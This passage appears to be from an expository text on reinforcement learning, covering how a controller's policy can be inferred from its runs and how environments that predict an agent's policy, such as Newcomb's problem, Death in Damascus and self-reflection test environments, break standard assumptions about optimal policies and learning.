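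The gap widens with the number of steps. A ten-step run visits 10 of the 1,023 rows that a deterministic heater can reach. Since 512 of those rows come just before the last action and each run visits only one of them, an observer needs at least 512 runs to see every row. In normal operation, it would take far more runs. If each reading independently has a one-in-ten chance of being cold, only about one run in a billion will start with nine cold readings.

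The missing responses are often the ones that would distinguish between candidate goals. If the goal is a warm second reading, as before, with some penalty for heating, the run "off, cold, heat, warm" fits any penalty from 0.0025 to 0.5. After a warm first reading, the controller would heat if the penalty was below 0.1 and stay off if it was above. But if somebody moves the controller, without reprogramming it, to a room where the first reading is always cold, it never responds to a warm one. Watching longer won't help, so the observer has to feed the controller a warm first reading or assume how it would respond.

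If we assume that the controller always responds in the same way to the latest reading and ignores everything else, one ten-step run that shows its response to each of the two possible readings determines all 349,525 rows. But this assumption excludes controllers that count cold readings or change their rule at step 11, and nothing in the run rules them out.

When the controller acts at random, an experimenter has to return it to the same history many times to measure the probability of an action, and Jiang notes that there is more than one way to do this. Suppose the controller uses a pseudo-random number generator to heat 80 per cent of the time after a cold reading. An experimenter who saves its whole memory and restores it each time will get the same action every time. One who restarts it with a new random seed each time and replays the same readings will see it heat in about 80 per cent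 of trials. Only the first method treats the generator's state as part of the history.

### When the environment responds to the policy

The coupling rule multiplies the policy's probabilities by the environment's, which assumes that the environment responds only to the history and the latest action. This assumption can fail if the environment has other information about the agent. Suppose a caretaker reads the controller's table before the first step and opens a window if the controller would heat after a cold reading. Two controllers that both start with off might then get a cold first reading with different probabilities, say 0.8 and 0.5, so no single value of Q(cold | off) would be right for both.

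Newcomb's problem is the best-known case. A player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing a thousand dollars. Beforehand, a predictor put a million dollars in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), the dilemma is that two principles of choice conflict. The contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always gains an extra thousand dollars. But if the prediction is accurate, players who take only the opaque box usually end up far richer.

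Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a version in which the predictor responds to the player's policy. They use a value of 10 for the full opaque box and 5 for the transparent one. If the player takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. Taking one box is then worth 10p on average and taking both is worth 10p + 5. The policy's expected reward is

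p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

For any fixed policy, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one, yet the best policy is to always take one. This could not happen in an ordinary environment, where the best policy would include any action that was worth 5 more under every policy. Bell and colleagues note that most versions of the problem avoid this by having the predictor guess the action itself with some fixed accuracy. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, taking one box is worth 9 and taking both is worth 6. These values depend only on the action, so the coupling rule applies as usual.

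Two of the earlier results about optimal policies also fail when the environment responds to the policy: Bellman's equation, which is the basis of backward recursion, and the result that some deterministic policy is always optimal. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts a traveller's policy and goes to one of two cities. The traveller then chooses a city and dies if Death is there. If survival is worth 10 and the traveller stays in Damascus with probability p, the expected reward is 20p(1 − p). This is 5 if the traveller tosses a fair coin and 0 if the traveller is certain to choose either city.

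Learning from experience may not find the best policy. Bell and colleagues consider learners that estimate the value of each action, keep trying all of them, and increasingly choose the one that seems best. They prove that such a learner can settle on a policy only if every action the policy takes is best given that the learner follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem this means always taking both boxes, which earns 5 instead of the 10 earned by always taking one.

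They give a more everyday example with self-driving cars. Suppose that, in an experiment, a car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which to expect, so they treat it the same way on both kinds of day. The results may favour careful driving. But once drivers know that the cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them more often, so the experiment would overstate the benefits of careful driving.

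The environment may respond to rows that the agent never uses. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) describes environments that can simulate the agent to find out what it would do. In one, the agent gets a reward of 1 at the start if it would take a certain action after a history that its rule makes impossible. Two agents that differ only in that row get rewards of 1 and 0, although they respond identically to everything that can happen to them. In such an environment the heater's rows for histories that begin with "heat" can matter, so its 32 tables no longer reduce to 8 behaviours.

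In another environment, a button appears a quarter of the time, and the agent gains 1 if it pushes the button and loses 1 if it doesn't. When there is no button, the agent loses 1 if it would have pushed one and gains 1 if it would not have. Always pushing yields an average of −0.5 per turn, and never pushing yields 0.5. Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.50 and −0.24 after 100,000 steps. Nothing the agents observed indicated that their rewards when there was no button depended on what they would do if there were one.

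*Embedded Agency* (2019) traces such problems to a real agent being part of the world it reasons about, so other reasoners can think about the agent and the world may contain approximate copies of it. We can restore the coupling rule by treating the policy as the agent's first action. For the two-step heater, this added action has 32 possible symbols, and the caretaker's decision to open the window depends on the symbol as it might on any other action. But the controller never sends the symbol. The caretaker learns it by reading the controller's table, so an observer who records only signals and readings would not see why the window was opened.
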